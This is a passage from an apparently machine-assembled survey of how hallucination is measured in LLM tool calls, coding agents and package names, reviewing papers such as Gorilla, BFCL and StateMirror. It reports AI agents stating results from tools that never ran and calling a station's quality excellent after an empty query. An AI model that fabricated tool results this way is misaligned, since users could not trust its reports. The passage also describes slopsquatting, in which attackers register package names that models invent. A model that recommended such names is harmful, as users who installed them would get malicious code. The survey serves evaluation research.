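The denominator can also reverse a ranking. *Evaluating LLM Trade-offs for Enterprise Automation* (Wrenn, Raykov and colleagues at IBM, 2026) ran six models eight times each on 29 requests for IT workflows. With the first version of the paper's system, gpt-oss-120b produced 192 structurally sound workflows in 232 runs (83%), and Mistral Small produced 77 (33%). But Mistral Small generated only 83 workflows in total, compared with 225 for gpt-oss-120b. Of the workflows each model generated, 93% of Mistral Small's were structurally sound, compared with 85% of gpt-oss-120b's.

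Outputs that fail to parse don't always come from hard items. *Towards Reliable VLM Judges* (2026), a study of models that interpret images, reports that fixing the output pipeline raised the share of Gemini 3 Flash's answers that parsed from 21% to 99% on the same 114 items. The average score over all items rose from 0.168 to 0.788. If unparsed answers scored zero, the average among parsed answers was about 0.8 both times, so the few that parsed before the fix were fairly representative, though an evaluator can't know this in advance.

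A hallucination rate measured only on outputs that parse can be meaningless when the compiler is stricter. In *How Far Can LLMs Go in Generating Android Lint Checks*, Fakorede, Siddique and colleagues (2026) asked four recent models to write programs that scan Android apps for problems. They counted a program as hallucinated if the compiler reported an unknown symbol or a method that did not fit the framework. Such errors accounted for 53% of compile failures, or 31% of all generated programs. These errors prevent compilation, so the rate among programs that compiled would have been zero.

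*Scaffold, Fill, Verify* (Chaves, Novais and Calvache, 2026), which compares two systems that build data pipelines, avoids the problem for pass rates by counting a missing or untested pipeline as a failure. The paper's reason is that an average over tested pipelines alone favours whichever system stops earlier. In Microsoft's similarity score, unparsed flows likewise score zero and stay in the average.

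### What reduced the inventions

Bassamzadeh and Methani report their results only as differences from a baseline. In the table below, "example definitions" describe the functions that appear in the retrieved examples, including their parameter keys. "Semantic definitions" describe functions that a separate search finds by comparing their descriptions with the user's request. Failure rates are in percentage points.

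| GPT-4 set-up | Compared with | Similarity | Unparsed | Made-up APIs | Made-up parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 examples + example definitions | Same, no definitions | 0 | +2.75 | −4.30 | −20.16 |
| 20 examples + example definitions | Same, no definitions | −0.01 | +2.29 | −2.17 | −6.93 |
| 20 examples + example definitions | Fine-tuned Codex | 0 | −5.30 | +1.70 | +1.11 |
| 20 examples + semantic definitions | Fine-tuned Codex | −0.01 | −1.43 | +1.21 | +6.76 |
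| 20 examples + both | Fine-tuned Codex | 0 | −2.74 | +0.94 | +2.03 |

The first two rows use an off-the-shelf retriever to choose the examples, and the other three use one trained to find examples with similar API calls.

With five examples, adding definitions cut the rate of made-up parameters by about 20 percentage points, but average similarity did not change. The similarity formula ignores parameters, and more flows failed to parse, which offset at least some of the benefit of fewer made-up API names. With 20 examples, adding definitions cut the rate of made-up parameters by only 7 points, probably because the model had already seen many of the right keys in the additional examples. Without definitions, going from 5 to 20 examples cut the rate by 15 points.

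A drop of 20 points could be from 60% to 40% or from 22% to 2%, and those would be very different systems. But the size of a drop does give a minimum for the starting rate. Moving from the weakest set-up to 20 better-chosen examples with definitions reduced made-up parameters by about 22 points, so at least about 22% of flows in the weakest set-up must have contained a made-up parameter.

With semantic definitions alone, GPT-4's rate of made-up parameters was 6.76 points higher than the fine-tuned model's. Bassamzadeh and Methani interpret this to mean that too many API descriptions can confuse the model. But this figure doesn't compare GPT-4 with and without definitions. Their tables together suggest that with the same retriever, 20 examples and no definitions, GPT-4's rate would have been about 8.7 points higher than the fine-tuned model's. If the tables are comparable, semantic definitions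 helped slightly, though much less than example definitions did.

The third row also shows that two models can have the same average similarity but different error rates. More of GPT-4's flows parsed than the fine-tuned model's, but more of the parsed ones contained made-up names. Overall, about three more of GPT-4's flows in every hundred avoided an automatic zero. Since the averages are equal, those flows that avoided a zero must have matched their reference answers slightly less well, on average, than the fine-tuned model's did.

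### New APIs and faulty checks

The original study left performance on newly added APIs to future work. *Plan with Code* chose ten APIs, removed every flow that used them from the fine-tuning data, and tested both approaches on 136 flows that needed them. The APIs were still valid, so the compiler could recognise their names.

GPT-4 with retrieval scored 0.07 higher on similarity than the fine-tuned model, and its rate of made-up API names was about 2 points lower. However, its unparsed rate was 12 points higher and its rate of made-up parameters 13 points higher. The rate of made-up names excludes the extra unparsed flows, of which there were about 17. If the fine-tuned model's rate was around 10%, made-up names in four of those 17 flows would cancel out GPT-4's advantage. The gain in similarity is better evidence that retrieval helps with new APIs than the lower rate of made-up names, because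 the similarity average includes all 136 flows.

A compiler check also depends on an accurate database. Microsoft's Teams page marks three versions of "Post a message" as deprecated, meaning users should no longer choose them. If the evaluator's database omits deprecated functions that still work, the compiler will count them as made up. The test flows used only public APIs, so the study does not show how well the check handles APIs that customers add themselves.

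Chaves and colleagues found that a single fault in a validator could change the result of a comparison. On the integration platform Digibee, the validator wrongly rejected some references to global variables (values stored for use across the platform). In 32 new test cases, each built several times, it rejected 12 valid pipelines for this reason, all of which ran when tested. Eleven of them came from the newer of two builders. The newer builder's pass rate was 9.4 points lower than the older one's when calculated from the validator's raw verdicts. After the researchers corrected for known validator errors, the gap was 1.6 points, too small to establish a difference. The validator also accepted an error code written as a decimal, which the platform rejected when that step ran.

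## API and tool calls: telling an invented tool from a wrong choice

Digibee's validator rejected working pipelines because one of its rules was faulty. A checker can also reject real names because its list is incomplete, and this risk affected how Patil and colleagues scored language models in *Gorilla*. They asked the models for one line of code that loads a machine-learning model from TorchHub, TensorFlow Hub or Hugging Face, three public collections. When a user wanted to transcribe recorded speech with TorchHub, for example, GPT-4 named a model that does not exist, and Claude chose the wrong library.

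The researchers compiled a database of 1,645 valid calls, with 94 from TorchHub, 626 from TensorFlow Hub and 925 from Hugging Face. GPT-4 was told to write ten requests for each call without naming the API.

To score an answer, a program parses the code into a syntax tree, which separates the function from its arguments, and searches the database for the same function and required arguments. For example, in the call `torch.hub.load('pytorch/vision', 'densenet121', pretrained=True)`, the program compares the function `torch.hub.load`, the repository `pytorch/vision` and the model `densenet121`, but ignores `pretrained=True` because that argument is optional.

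A call is correct if it matches the database entry that the request needs. If it matches no entry, it is a hallucination, which the paper describes as "invoking an entirely imagined tool". If it uses a real API wrongly, for instance by loading a model built for another task, it is an error.

The table shows GPT-4's results on TorchHub in 2023. The percentages are consistent with a test set of 186 requests, which is the total used to calculate the counts in brackets.

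| What GPT-4 received | Correct | Hallucination | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| The request only | 38.7% (72) | 36.6% (68) | 24.7% (46) |
| Plus the top result of a keyword search | 35.5% (66) | 11.3% (21) | 53.2% (99) |
| Plus the top result of a search by meaning | 59.1% (110) | 1.1% (2) | 39.8% (74) |
| Plus the right database entry | 66.1% (123) | 0.5% (1) | 33.3% (62) |

With keyword search, hallucinations fell by more than two thirds, but GPT-4 got six fewer requests right. Errors more than doubled, so GPT-4 had mostly replaced invented models with real ones that did not fit the request. All three numbers should be reported, because the hallucination rate alone would suggest a great improvement and accuracy alone would suggest a slight decline.

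The error label is less reliable than the hallucination label. Even with the right entry in the prompt, a third of GPT-4's calls counted as errors, as did 32% to 33% of the calls by GPT-3.5, Claude and Patil and colleagues' own model (also called Gorilla). Models of such different quality are unlikely to make real mistakes at nearly the same rate, so some of these "errors" probably come from the requests or the matching. For example, a strict match with the reference would reject a call to a different model that does the job equally well.

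### Real models that match nothing

TorchHub is small enough to list in full, but the database held only 925 of Hugging Face's roughly 200,000 models, the most downloaded ones for each type of task. Under the definition, a call to any of the other Hugging Face models would count as a hallucination.

Because of this problem, Patil and colleagues checked the other systems' Hugging Face answers only for the right domain, meaning the type of task, such as image classification. They compared this to a multiple-choice question. The change avoids counting real models as invented, but it also lets an invented model pass if its domain is right. GPT-4's hallucination rates of 36.6% on TorchHub and 37.2% on Hugging Face therefore measure different things, even though they are almost equal.

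Only the Gorilla model's answers had to match entries on Hugging Face. This test is stricter, but the researchers had trained Gorilla on the same database, so it had learned to name models in it. A model without this training could name just as many real models and still match fewer entries.

TensorFlow Hub has the same gap on a smaller scale. The researchers left out its first version and dropped 175 of the 801 models in its second for poor documentation. GPT-4's hallucination rate there was 78.7%. Some of the calls counted as hallucinations may have named real models, and only checking the unmatched names could show how many.

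### Supplying the full list of functions

An evaluator can avoid relying on an incomplete registry by giving the model every function it may use. The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, from the same research group, supplies the functions with each request, so a call to any other name is certainly an invention.

*The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL)* (Patil, Mao and colleagues, 2025) kept the syntax-tree matching and added tests of whether a model can abstain and work through several steps. The matcher compares each call with a reference, which *Notation Matters* (2026) praises for avoiding the cost and variance of a language model as judge. But a call to the wrong function on the list and a call to a nonexistent function both fail to match, just as the Teams step and the invented Slack step received the same overlap score.

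According to EvalScope's *bfcl v4*, the documentation of a tool that runs the benchmark, the current version's overall score has these weights:

| Part | Weight |
|---|---|
| Agentic tasks (web search and memory) | 40% |
| Conversations of several turns | 30% |
| "Live" single-turn calls | 10% |
| "Non-live" single-turn calls | 10% |
| Hallucination | 10% |

In the hallucination part, none of the supplied functions can fulfil the request, so the model should call nothing. Some of the longer conversations also lack a needed function or parameter.

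The hallucination part fails models for wrong choices as well as invented functions, so it does not measure how often they invent functions. If the user wants to send a Slack message and the only function available is `post_teams_message`, a model fails whether it wrongly chooses that function or invents one called `post_to_slack`. The benchmark also has "relevance" tests, in which at least one function does fit. *The Amazon Nova Family of Models* (2025) points out that these check whether the model recognises that a function fits, but not whether it writes the call correctly. EvalScope lists them as not counting towards the final score.

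The overall score is even less informative about inventions. Failing every hallucination test would lower a model's score by at most 10 points, while the scores in LLM Reference's *BFCL*, an unofficial copy of the leaderboard, ranged from 7.2 to 77.5 in October 2026. An evaluator interested in inventions should read the results by category, then sort the failed calls by whether the function was on the list.

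Even when the prompt lists every available tool, models sometimes call a plausible tool name instead of the one listed. In *Understanding and Mitigating Hallucination Escape in Tool-Using LLM Agents*, Qi, Tang and colleagues (2026) took requests from the leaderboard and another benchmark and replaced the correct tool with an equivalent one under a different name. Llama 3.1 8B then chose an unavailable or incorrect tool for 50.4% of requests, up from 22.7% with the original names. For four recent, stronger models, the rates rose from between 3.9% and 8.6% to between 19.6% and 31.4%.

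To find out why, Qi and colleagues removed the tool list and had six models answer each request ten times. A model's most common tool name for a request appeared in 61% to 78% of its answers on average, depending on the model. When the real tool had a different name, the models made more errors on requests where the most common name made up a larger share of their answers. This tendency to repeat a particular name is a plausible source of names like `post_to_slack`.

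Training can make a model rely more on familiar names. When Qi and colleagues applied *Gorilla*'s training method to Llama 3.1 8B, the failure rate fell from 22.7% to 13.2% with the original names but rose from 50.4% to 58.9% with the new ones. Tests that use only familiar names would miss this increase. The metric counts invented tools and wrong choices together, so it cannot show how many of the extra failures were inventions.

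### Removing the needed tool

*The Reasoning Trap* (Yin, Sha and colleagues, 2025) introduces SimpleToolHalluBench, a benchmark that covers only cases in which the right tool is missing. It includes 296 tools, with two requests for each. GPT-4o wrote the requests, and human annotators removed those that a model could partly answer from its own knowledge.

In the no-tool test, the user names a tool but the model has none. One user asked the model to find the address of Blue Elephant Restaurant with `get_restaurant_address`. Qwen2.5-7B replied that it had used the tool and gave the address as "123 Delicious St, Foodville, USA". In the distractor test, the model has one irrelevant tool, such as a calculator for a question about the weather.

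DeepSeek-R1, a language model, judged the responses. It was instructed to count a response as a hallucination if the tested model claimed to have the missing tool, called it, tried to create it, used the irrelevant tool or answered the question directly. Responses that said the tool was unavailable or gave an example of how one would use it counted as correct.

These rules combine several kinds of failure. Calling an absent weather tool invents a tool, making up an address invents a value, and calling the calculator is a wrong choice. The distractor rate in particular is not a rate of invented tools.

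Evaluators also disagree about whether to accept direct answers. *UniACE* (2026), which uses a language model to score the leaderboard's no-function cases, accepts a direct answer as long as the model calls no irrelevant tool. This is reasonable because some of those requests are general knowledge questions. Yin and colleagues' rule makes sense for requests that nobody can answer without the tool. The same response could pass one test and fail the other, so the two tests' rates are not comparable.

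Yin and colleagues compared standard models with versions that reason at length before answering. The table gives the percentage of hallucinated responses.

| Model | No tool, standard → reasoning | Irrelevant tool, standard → reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62.5 → 96.3 | 99.7 → 100 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 34.8 → 74.3 | 54.7 → 78.7 |
| Qwen3 4B | 3.4 → 29.4 | 24.0 → 32.1 |
| Qwen3 8B | 4.1 → 5.4 | 36.2 → 56.8 |
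| Qwen3 32B | 5.1 → 8.8 | 46.6 → 50.7 |
| Qwen3 235B | 3.7 → 6.1 | 23.3 → 30.7 |
| DeepSeek 671B | 10.8 → 17.6 | 33.8 → 42.6 |
| Kimi K2 | 1.0 → 4.4 | 15.5 → 21.3 |

The reasoning version did worse in all 16 comparisons. Some of the differences are small (a rise from 4.1% to 5.4% is about four more responses out of 296), but chance is unlikely to explain why they all go in the same direction. None of these models is newer than 2025, so the rates themselves may no longer apply.

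The training experiments test the cause more directly. Yin and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 7B on tool-use tasks with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful results. One copy had to reason before each tool call, and the other called tools directly.

| Qwen2.5 7B | No tool | Irrelevant tool | Reward on the training task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 34.8% | 54.7% | 0.22 |
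| Trained without reasoning | 41.4% | 63.6% | 0.28 |
| Trained with reasoning | 90.2% | 100% | 0.45 |

Yin and colleagues conclude that the increase is associated with the reasoning step itself more than with reinforcement learning in general. The two copies had the same data and settings, which supports this conclusion. However, the copy that reasoned also learned the task much better. It might call tools more readily because it was trained more successfully, whatever the method, on tasks where a call was always possible. But training on school mathematics problems, which involve no tools, also raised both rates, which is evidence against that explanation.

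The copy trained with reasoning improved from 13.6 to 23.5 on the Berkeley leaderboard's basic multi-turn tests, but its rate of hallucinated responses in the no-tool test rose from about a third to nine tenths. Someone who looked only at the multi-turn score would have missed the increase in hallucination.

An instruction to use only the provided tools barely helped, lowering the no-tool rate from 90.2% to 87.5%. Further training on examples of honest refusals and correct calls lowered it to 55.8%, but the reward on the original task fell from 0.45 to 0.34.

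### When the harness never runs the tool

A model may also report a result from a tool that exists but never ran. In *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do*, Gurram (2026) tested 13 agents, models that call tools repeatedly to complete a task, using simulated tools for tasks such as checking the weather or booking an appointment. Gurram counted a run as fabricated if the agent received no tool output but its final answer stated a result that only a tool could have given. The rate ranged from 0% for GPT-4o and Qwen2.5 7B to 42.5% for Hermes 3, a model based on Llama 3.1 8B.

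Much of this came from the harness, the program that reads the model's text, runs the tools and returns their results. A model was supposed to write a call, wait for the result and then answer, but some models wrote the call and a final answer together. The harness then accepted the final answer and ended the run without making the call, so the answer contained the model's guess at the tool's result. This happened in 462 of the 469 runs in which a proprietary model executed no tool.

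A different harness could have stopped the model after the call, run the tool and returned a real result. Qwen2.5 14B made tool calls in 61% of runs with Gurram's harness and in 93.5% with the model's native function-calling format. A fabrication rate therefore depends on both the model and the harness, and a ranking of models might change with another harness.

The rates are also lower bounds, because Gurram detected fabrication with fixed rules that caught only about two thirds of the cases a language model judge flagged. For Gemini 2.0 Flash, the rules gave a fabrication rate of 38.5% and the judge gave 65.5%.

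Comparing answers with the benchmark's references hid most of the problem. The references only described the tasks, as in "Weather analysis for Mumbai", so Gemini 2.0 Flash's fabricated answers could pass by mentioning the right city, and a simple text comparison gave the model a score of 63.4%. When Gurram instead checked which tools had run, with which arguments, what they had changed and whether the values in the answer came from their results, the score on the same 306 runs was 5.6%.

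The benchmark also stored a supposedly correct sequence of calls for each task, but in 360 of 945 tasks the sequence contradicted the request, for example by using a different product or date. Gurram had to rebuild the correct calls from the requests. Scoring against the stored sequences would have lowered average accuracy from 46.8% to 27.5%.

### Failed calls in coding agents

Coding agents work in a project folder, where the registry consists of the files, packages and commands that exist at that moment. Shan, Huo and colleagues (2026), in *StateMirror*, call an action hallucinated if it relies on something that is false in that environment. If $\phi(a)$ is the set of conditions that action $a$ assumes, and $s$ is the state of the environment just before it, the violated conditions are

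$$H(a,s)=\{p\in\phi(a) : p \text{ is false in } s\},$$

and the action is hallucinated if this set is not empty. For instance, `from dvc import DVC` assumes that a package called `dvc` exists and that it contains something called `DVC`. In one project, only the first was true.

Shan and colleagues examined 4,398 runs of the coding agent SWE-agent from a public collection released in 2024. A program picked out calls that failed or that the harness rejected. Two of the researchers then inspected the folder's state before each call, and a third settled disagreements. They confirmed that 9,595 of 120,801 calls (7.9%) were hallucinated, and 43.9% of runs contained at least one such call.

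Inventions also cluster within runs. Unsuccessful runs averaged about 30 calls, and 8.2% of their calls were hallucinated. If each call had the same independent chance of being hallucinated, roughly nine in ten runs of that length would contain at least one hallucinated call. Only 46.6% did, and those runs averaged 5.3 hallucinated calls each. Agents that hallucinate one call tend to hallucinate more, so a mention-level rate cannot predict how many runs are affected.

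Human checking is necessary because a failed call is not always a hallucinated one. A coding agent may make a program fail on purpose, for example to reproduce a bug. In a later test set of 2,508 suspicious actions from four agent systems, annotators confirmed only 1,401 as hallucinated, so counting them all would have raised the total by almost 80%. The screening can also miss hallucinated calls that ran without an error, since it only covers calls that returned one.

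Not all of the 9,595 calls contain an invented name. About 13% broke a tool's rules for arguments. One agent wrote `search_file "ClassDef" 100 1200` to search lines 100 to 1200, but the tool takes the second argument as a file name, so it looked for a file called `100`. The agent had misused a real tool, which *Gorilla* would call an error. Another boundary case is a call that imports `numpy` on a system where it isn't installed. The package exists, but not on that system, so the label depends on the choice of registry.

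Shan and colleagues' detector, also called StateMirror, checks these conditions before the action runs. On the test set, 94% of its warnings were right, and it found 72% of the hallucinated calls. Many of the false alarms occurred because the detector checked a snapshot taken too early, before the action itself or an earlier step had created the files in question.

The team also tried the detector on a newer model, Qwen3.8, where the detector raised a warning worth acting on in 79 of 475 runs (17%). This rate can't be compared directly with the 43.9% because the detector misses some cases. Shan and colleagues replayed those 79 runs up to the warning and then blocked the faulty action. Blocking these invented names reduced the agent's time by 16% and its token use by 12%, but the agent solved 48 of the 79 tasks with or without blocking.

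### Real tools with invented identifiers

A call can name a real tool, use the right parameters and still contain an identifier the model made up. *The Semantic Training Gap* (Chethan, 2026) measured this with Qwen3 32B and simulated data for five factories and a warehouse. The 72 questions used ordinary words, such as "the bonding station", while the tools needed an identifier such as `S4`. When the tools accepted any text, the model invented an identifier in 31 of the 72 calls, or 43%. Typical inventions were `BOND-1`, `CNC-BAY-A` and `TABLET-PRESS-1`.

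With so few calls, the 95% interval is wide, from about 32% to 55%. The test was also artificially hard, because nothing in "bonding station" suggests `S4`. A careful agent would have looked up the identifier or asked for it. The result is best read as a warning about tools that require internal codes without showing them.

When each parameter accepted only the plant's real identifiers, the model invented none and all 72 calls were correct. The lists of allowed identifiers also described each one, which probably helped the model choose. A list without descriptions would still prevent invented identifiers such as `BOND-1`, as schema constraints generally do, but a model could choose the wrong real one, such as `S3`, the riveting station.

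A wrong but valid argument can make an agent fail a task it would otherwise solve. In paired runs of the same task, Gurram changed one argument of the first call after the model had written it, for example from London to Manchester. When the changed call ran without errors, agents failed 186 of the 277 tasks they otherwise solved. It was rare for an agent to notice the error and repeat the call. A registry check would not catch a change from London to Manchester, because both cities exist.

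An invented identifier should be easier to notice, but only if the tool reports it. While developing the system on a simulated aerospace plant, Chethan asked an agent about quality problems at the bonding station. The agent searched the database for `BOND-1`, which does not exist, and got no rows. It concluded that there had been no failures and reported that quality at the station was excellent. In fact, the station had the highest rate of quality problems on the line that week.

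It is unclear how often this happened in the experiment. According to the text, 27 of the 31 invented identifiers led to empty results, which the agent misread as "no data available" or "no issues found". But the results table lists 27 empty results separately from the 31 invented identifiers, as if they came from valid queries.

Chethan's remedy was to check each identifier before the query runs. If the agent sends `BOND-1`, it gets an error with the valid options, `S1` to `S6`, and can try again with `S4`. Each error also gives the evaluator a record of the rejected identifier, which an empty result does not.

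## Software package names: how a better registry check changed the measured rate

Checking an identifier before a query runs, as Chethan did, requires a complete list of the real ones. Software packages, which are bundles of reusable code, are listed in public registries. Most Python packages are on PyPI and most JavaScript packages are on npm, and a single command (`pip install` or `npm install`, followed by a name) downloads one. Even with public lists, the measured rates of invented names depend on how the check is done. They fell by about a fifth when Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, rechecked almost 200,000 model outputs.

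Invented package names are also a security risk. Anyone with an email address can publish on PyPI or npm, and neither registry reviews first uploads. An attacker can look for names that models tend to invent and publish malicious code under them, which is known as slopsquatting. Anyone who then installs one of these packages on a model's advice gets the malicious code.

### The 2024 baseline

Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues (2024), in *We Have a Package for You!*, gave 16 models programming questions from Stack Overflow, along with tasks that another model had written from the descriptions of popular packages. All 16 wrote Python and 14 also wrote JavaScript, producing 576,000 code samples in total. On average, 5.2% of the packages named by commercial models did not exist, compared with 21.7% for open models. These rates are now out of date, but later studies have reused the prompts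 and much of the method.

An `import` statement names a module, the unit of code that a program loads, and a module can have a different name from the package that contains it. Spracklen and colleagues therefore did not rely on import statements to find package names. They collected names from install commands, which appeared in only 7% of the outputs. They also showed each model its own code and asked which packages the code needed, then asked which packages the original task needed. They counted a name as a hallucination if it was missing from the relevant list of all packages on PyPI or npm on 10 January 2024.

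The researchers describe their results as a lower bound, because attackers may already have registered some invented names, which would then appear on the package lists and be counted as real. But a list can also lack real packages, which raises the measured rate, so the true rate could be higher or lower than the measured one.

Of the 76,489 distinct Python names counted as invented, only 133 belonged to packages that had disappeared from PyPI. Another 6,705 were the names of real JavaScript packages, but they still count as invented because `pip install` does not search npm.

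### Two lookups, two rounds and a date

Churilov gave the same prompts to five newer models, which the paper dates between October 2025 and March 2026: Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2. Each model was given 39,969 prompts once in April 2026. Five of Sonnet's answers are missing, which leaves 199,840 answers in total.

The first three versions of the paper compared the names with package lists from 2025. Version 4, from November 2026, replaces all of their numbers. It first removes four kinds of text that Churilov does not count as package hallucinations: stray fragments such as file paths, modules built into the language, names that the registry's rules forbid, and module names that belong to real packages.

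For the last of these, if a Python name occurred only in import statements, Churilov looked it up in a public table that matches about 1,157 common module names to their packages. If the table led to a real package, the code was correct. But if a model had put the name after `pip install` even once, the name remained suspect. That command downloads whatever exists under that exact name, so using it with a module name can be dangerous even when the name is correct in an import statement.

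This left 2,464 names to look up. Churilov queried two sources for each name on 7 November 2026 and again at least 12 hours later. Churilov classed a name as absent only if both sources reported no such package in both rounds, and as "unknown" if the sources disagreed or one returned an error.

A package that existed in November might not have existed in April, when the model generated its name. Churilov therefore compared the package's creation date with the time of the output.

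| What the lookups found | Verdict |
|---|---|
| No package in either round | Invented |
| A package created before the model wrote the name | Real |
| A package created after the model wrote the name | Invented, then registered |
| A package created while a batch of outputs was running | Unknown |

The final row is needed because some outputs came from batch jobs, for which only the start and end times are available.

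This method is much better than a single lookup, but a PyPI package that its owner deleted between April and November could still look as if it had never existed. The small number of deleted packages in the 2024 data suggests that this has little effect.

### Most of the correction came from import statements

The table shows how many mentions of supposedly invented packages each correction removed. The last column gives the mention-level rate, the share of all package mentions that refer to invented packages.

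| Model | Invented mentions | Module name of a real package | Package already existed | Name the registry would reject | Unknown or other | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1,394 → 1,098 | 189 | 51 | 44 | 12 | 4.62% → 3.63% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1,866 → 1,407 | 202 | 63 | 169 | 25 | 5.41% → 4.09% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1,974 → 1,625 | 207 | 77 | 49 | 16 | 5.80% → 4.77% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 1,531 → 1,251 | 164 | 63 | 36 | 17 | 5.89% → 4.80% |
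| GPT-5.4-mini | 1,190 → 982 | 144 | 45 | 7 | 12 | 6.10% → 5.02% |
| All five | 7,955 → 6,363 | 906 | 299 | 305 | 82 | |

The old check's biggest fault was that it looked up module names as if they were package names. More than half of the 1,592 removed mentions were correct import statements, and only 299 were of packages missing from the old lists. Updating the registry data alone would have lowered the count by about 4%, while recognising module names lowered it by 11%.

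Those 906 mentions involve 54 distinct names, an average of about 17 mentions each. These names make up only about 2% of the distinct suspect names, so an evaluator who reported only a name-level rate would hardly have noticed the error. The pattern suggests that checking the most frequent "inventions" by hand before publishing a rate would be an easy precaution.

Excluding names that a registry would reject is more debatable. It makes sense in a study of slopsquatting, because an attacker cannot register an invalid name, such as one that contains a line break. But if a model did write such a name in an install command, the command would fail, and the name would be an invention in the sense used here. The choice matters most for Claude Sonnet 4.6, whose rate would be about 4.6% instead of 4.1% with these names included. Some of the names may be extraction errors, which should be left out.

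The unknown names affect the rate much less. Even if all of them were invented, no model's rate would rise by more than 0.07 percentage points.

The method can still overcount or undercount inventions. The table of module names covers only common ones, so a correct import of an obscure package can count as an invention. The extraction misses packages in requirements files (lists of what a program needs) and all but the first package in a `pip install` command.

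Churilov concludes that the 2026 models are at the level of the best commercial models of 2024, since their rates lie between GPT-4 Turbo's 3.59% and the commercial average of 5.2%. The comparison is loose because the two studies measure different things, even though both divide invented mentions by all mentions. Spracklen and colleagues asked the models directly for package names and collected 2.23 million, or almost four per code sample. Churilov took package mentions from install commands and import statements, and the reported counts and rates imply about 0.7 mentions per output.

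Nobody has applied the new corrections to the 2024 outputs. The prompts have been public since January 2025, so the 2026 models may have seen them in training. The finding that open models have caught up is based only on DeepSeek V3.2, and it is unclear which model produced that result, because DeepSeek's service returned the identifier for V4 Flash during the run.

### Names that all five models invent

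A name that several companies' models invent is especially useful to an attacker, who can reach users of all those models with one package. Earlier versions of Churilov's paper reported 127 names that all five models had invented, and version 4 reports 104.

The difference of 23 understates the correction, because the 127 was itself a mistake. The stored data contain 121 Python names that met the old definition, not 109, so the original list should have had 139 names. This is what happened to them:

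| | Python | JavaScript |
|---|---|---|
| On the old list, after the recount | 121 | 18 |
| Correct import statements | −26 | 0 |
| Package already existed | −3 | −2 |
| Extraction error | −1 | 0 |
| Unknown | −3 | 0 |
| Still invented | 88 | 16 |

Over a fifth of the Python names on the old list were correct imports, a far higher share than among all suspect names. This makes sense because models tend to agree on correct names and differ in the ones they make up. In the 2024 study, 81% of the distinct invented names were each produced by only one of the 16 models. When every model produces the same supposedly invented name, an evaluator should first suspect an error in the registry check.

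Still, 104 names remained after all the checks. Churilov suggests that tutorials often call a package by its module name or an informal name, and that models from different companies learn the same mistake from those tutorials. This explanation is plausible but untested.

Of the 104 names, 54 differ by one character from a registered package name. Churilov had previously counted names within two characters, which covers 81 of the 104. That count is not very informative, because PyPI has about 857,000 names and npm about 4.2 million, so many made-up names will resemble a real one by chance.

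Attackers cannot exploit every invented name, so the rate of invented names is higher than the rate of names open to attack. Four of the JavaScript names begin with a prefix that belongs to an organisation, so no outsider can register them. PyPI also prohibits some names.

### The worst model per mention has the lowest rate per output

GPT-5.4-mini has the highest rate of the five models per package mention and the lowest per output. The last column of the table is calculated from the two before it.

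| Model | Mention-level rate | Output-level rate | Refusals | Output-level rate without refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.63% | 2.34% | 1.27% | 2.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.09% | 2.75% | 18.77% | 3.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.77% | 3.39% | 8.11% | 3.7% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 4.80% | 2.66% | 1.97% | 2.7% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 5.02% | 2.15% | 31.51% | 3.1% |

The main reason is that GPT-5.4-mini refused almost a third of the prompts. A refusal names no packages, so it doesn't affect the mention-level rate. But it counts as an output with no invented packages, which lowers the output-level rate. Leaving out refusals moves GPT-5.4-mini from first place to third.

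It does not move to last place because its answers also mention fewer packages, about 0.7 each, compared with 0.9 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 1.1 for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

Chance could explain some of these rankings. The mention-level rates of Gemini, DeepSeek and GPT-5.4-mini do not differ significantly, nor do the output-level rates of GPT-5.4-mini and Claude Haiku. A safer conclusion is that GPT-5.4-mini is among the worst by one measure and among the best by the other.

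The word "refusal" is also misleading here. Churilov applies it to any response without usable code, including an empty one. Some of the Stack Overflow questions do not call for code, as Spracklen and colleagues point out, so a response without code may be a good answer. GPT-5.4-mini was also run at its lowest reasoning setting to save money, and it may refuse less at a higher one. Still, reporting the refusal rate next to the invention rate shows readers that a low invention rate may come from answering less often.

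Even without refusals, models can rank differently depending on whether inventions are measured per package or per response. *PackMonitor* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) ran 1,000 tests on each of five small open models from 2023 and 2024. CodeLlama invented 6.3% of the packages it named and Llama 3 invented 4.9%, but only 2.7% of CodeLlama's responses contained an invention, compared with 6.4% of Llama 3's. CodeLlama's 63 inventions came from about 27 responses, while Llama 3's 80 came from about 64.

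In *WildCode Revisited*, Khanmohammadi, Roy and colleagues (2025) classed 285 of 1,984 distinct Python modules (14.4%) from real ChatGPT conversations in 2023 and 2024 as invented. Of these, 210 appeared only once, while all the modules that appeared in hundreds of code snippets were real. The mention-level rate must therefore have been much lower than the name-level rate of 14.4%.

The measured rate also depends on the prompts. Across Churilov's five models, 2.3% to 3.1% of package mentions were invented on the two sets of Stack Overflow questions, compared with 4.8% to 5.4% on the two sets of model-written tasks. Changing the mix of the two in a benchmark would therefore change the rate measured for the same model.

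### Built-in modules, dated lists and unreachable addresses

A check against PyPI can also mark modules such as `math` and `json` as invented, because they come with Python and need no package. Djire, Barr and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code*, asked eight small open models to recommend packages for tasks in four programming languages. Without a list of built-in modules, the measured rates of invented Python packages would have been up to 9.4 percentage points too high.

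The same correction removed nothing from Churilov's data, probably because the earlier versions had already filtered out built-in modules. An evaluator therefore cannot subtract one study's correction from another study's results.

Djire and colleagues compared names with registry lists from 4 March 2026. Anyone with a dated list can repeat the check and get the same answer, whereas a live registry changes every day. But a dated list fits only outputs from around the same date. In Churilov's data, the 2025 lists lacked 161 names whose packages existed before the models named them. A November lookup that ignored creation dates would have made the opposite mistake, counting 25 names as real although they were registered only after the models wrote them. Saving each live response with its date, as Churilov did, combines most of the advantages of both methods. Where neither is possible, an evaluator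 can estimate from a sample how many real names a list lacks, as the section on evaluation design explains.

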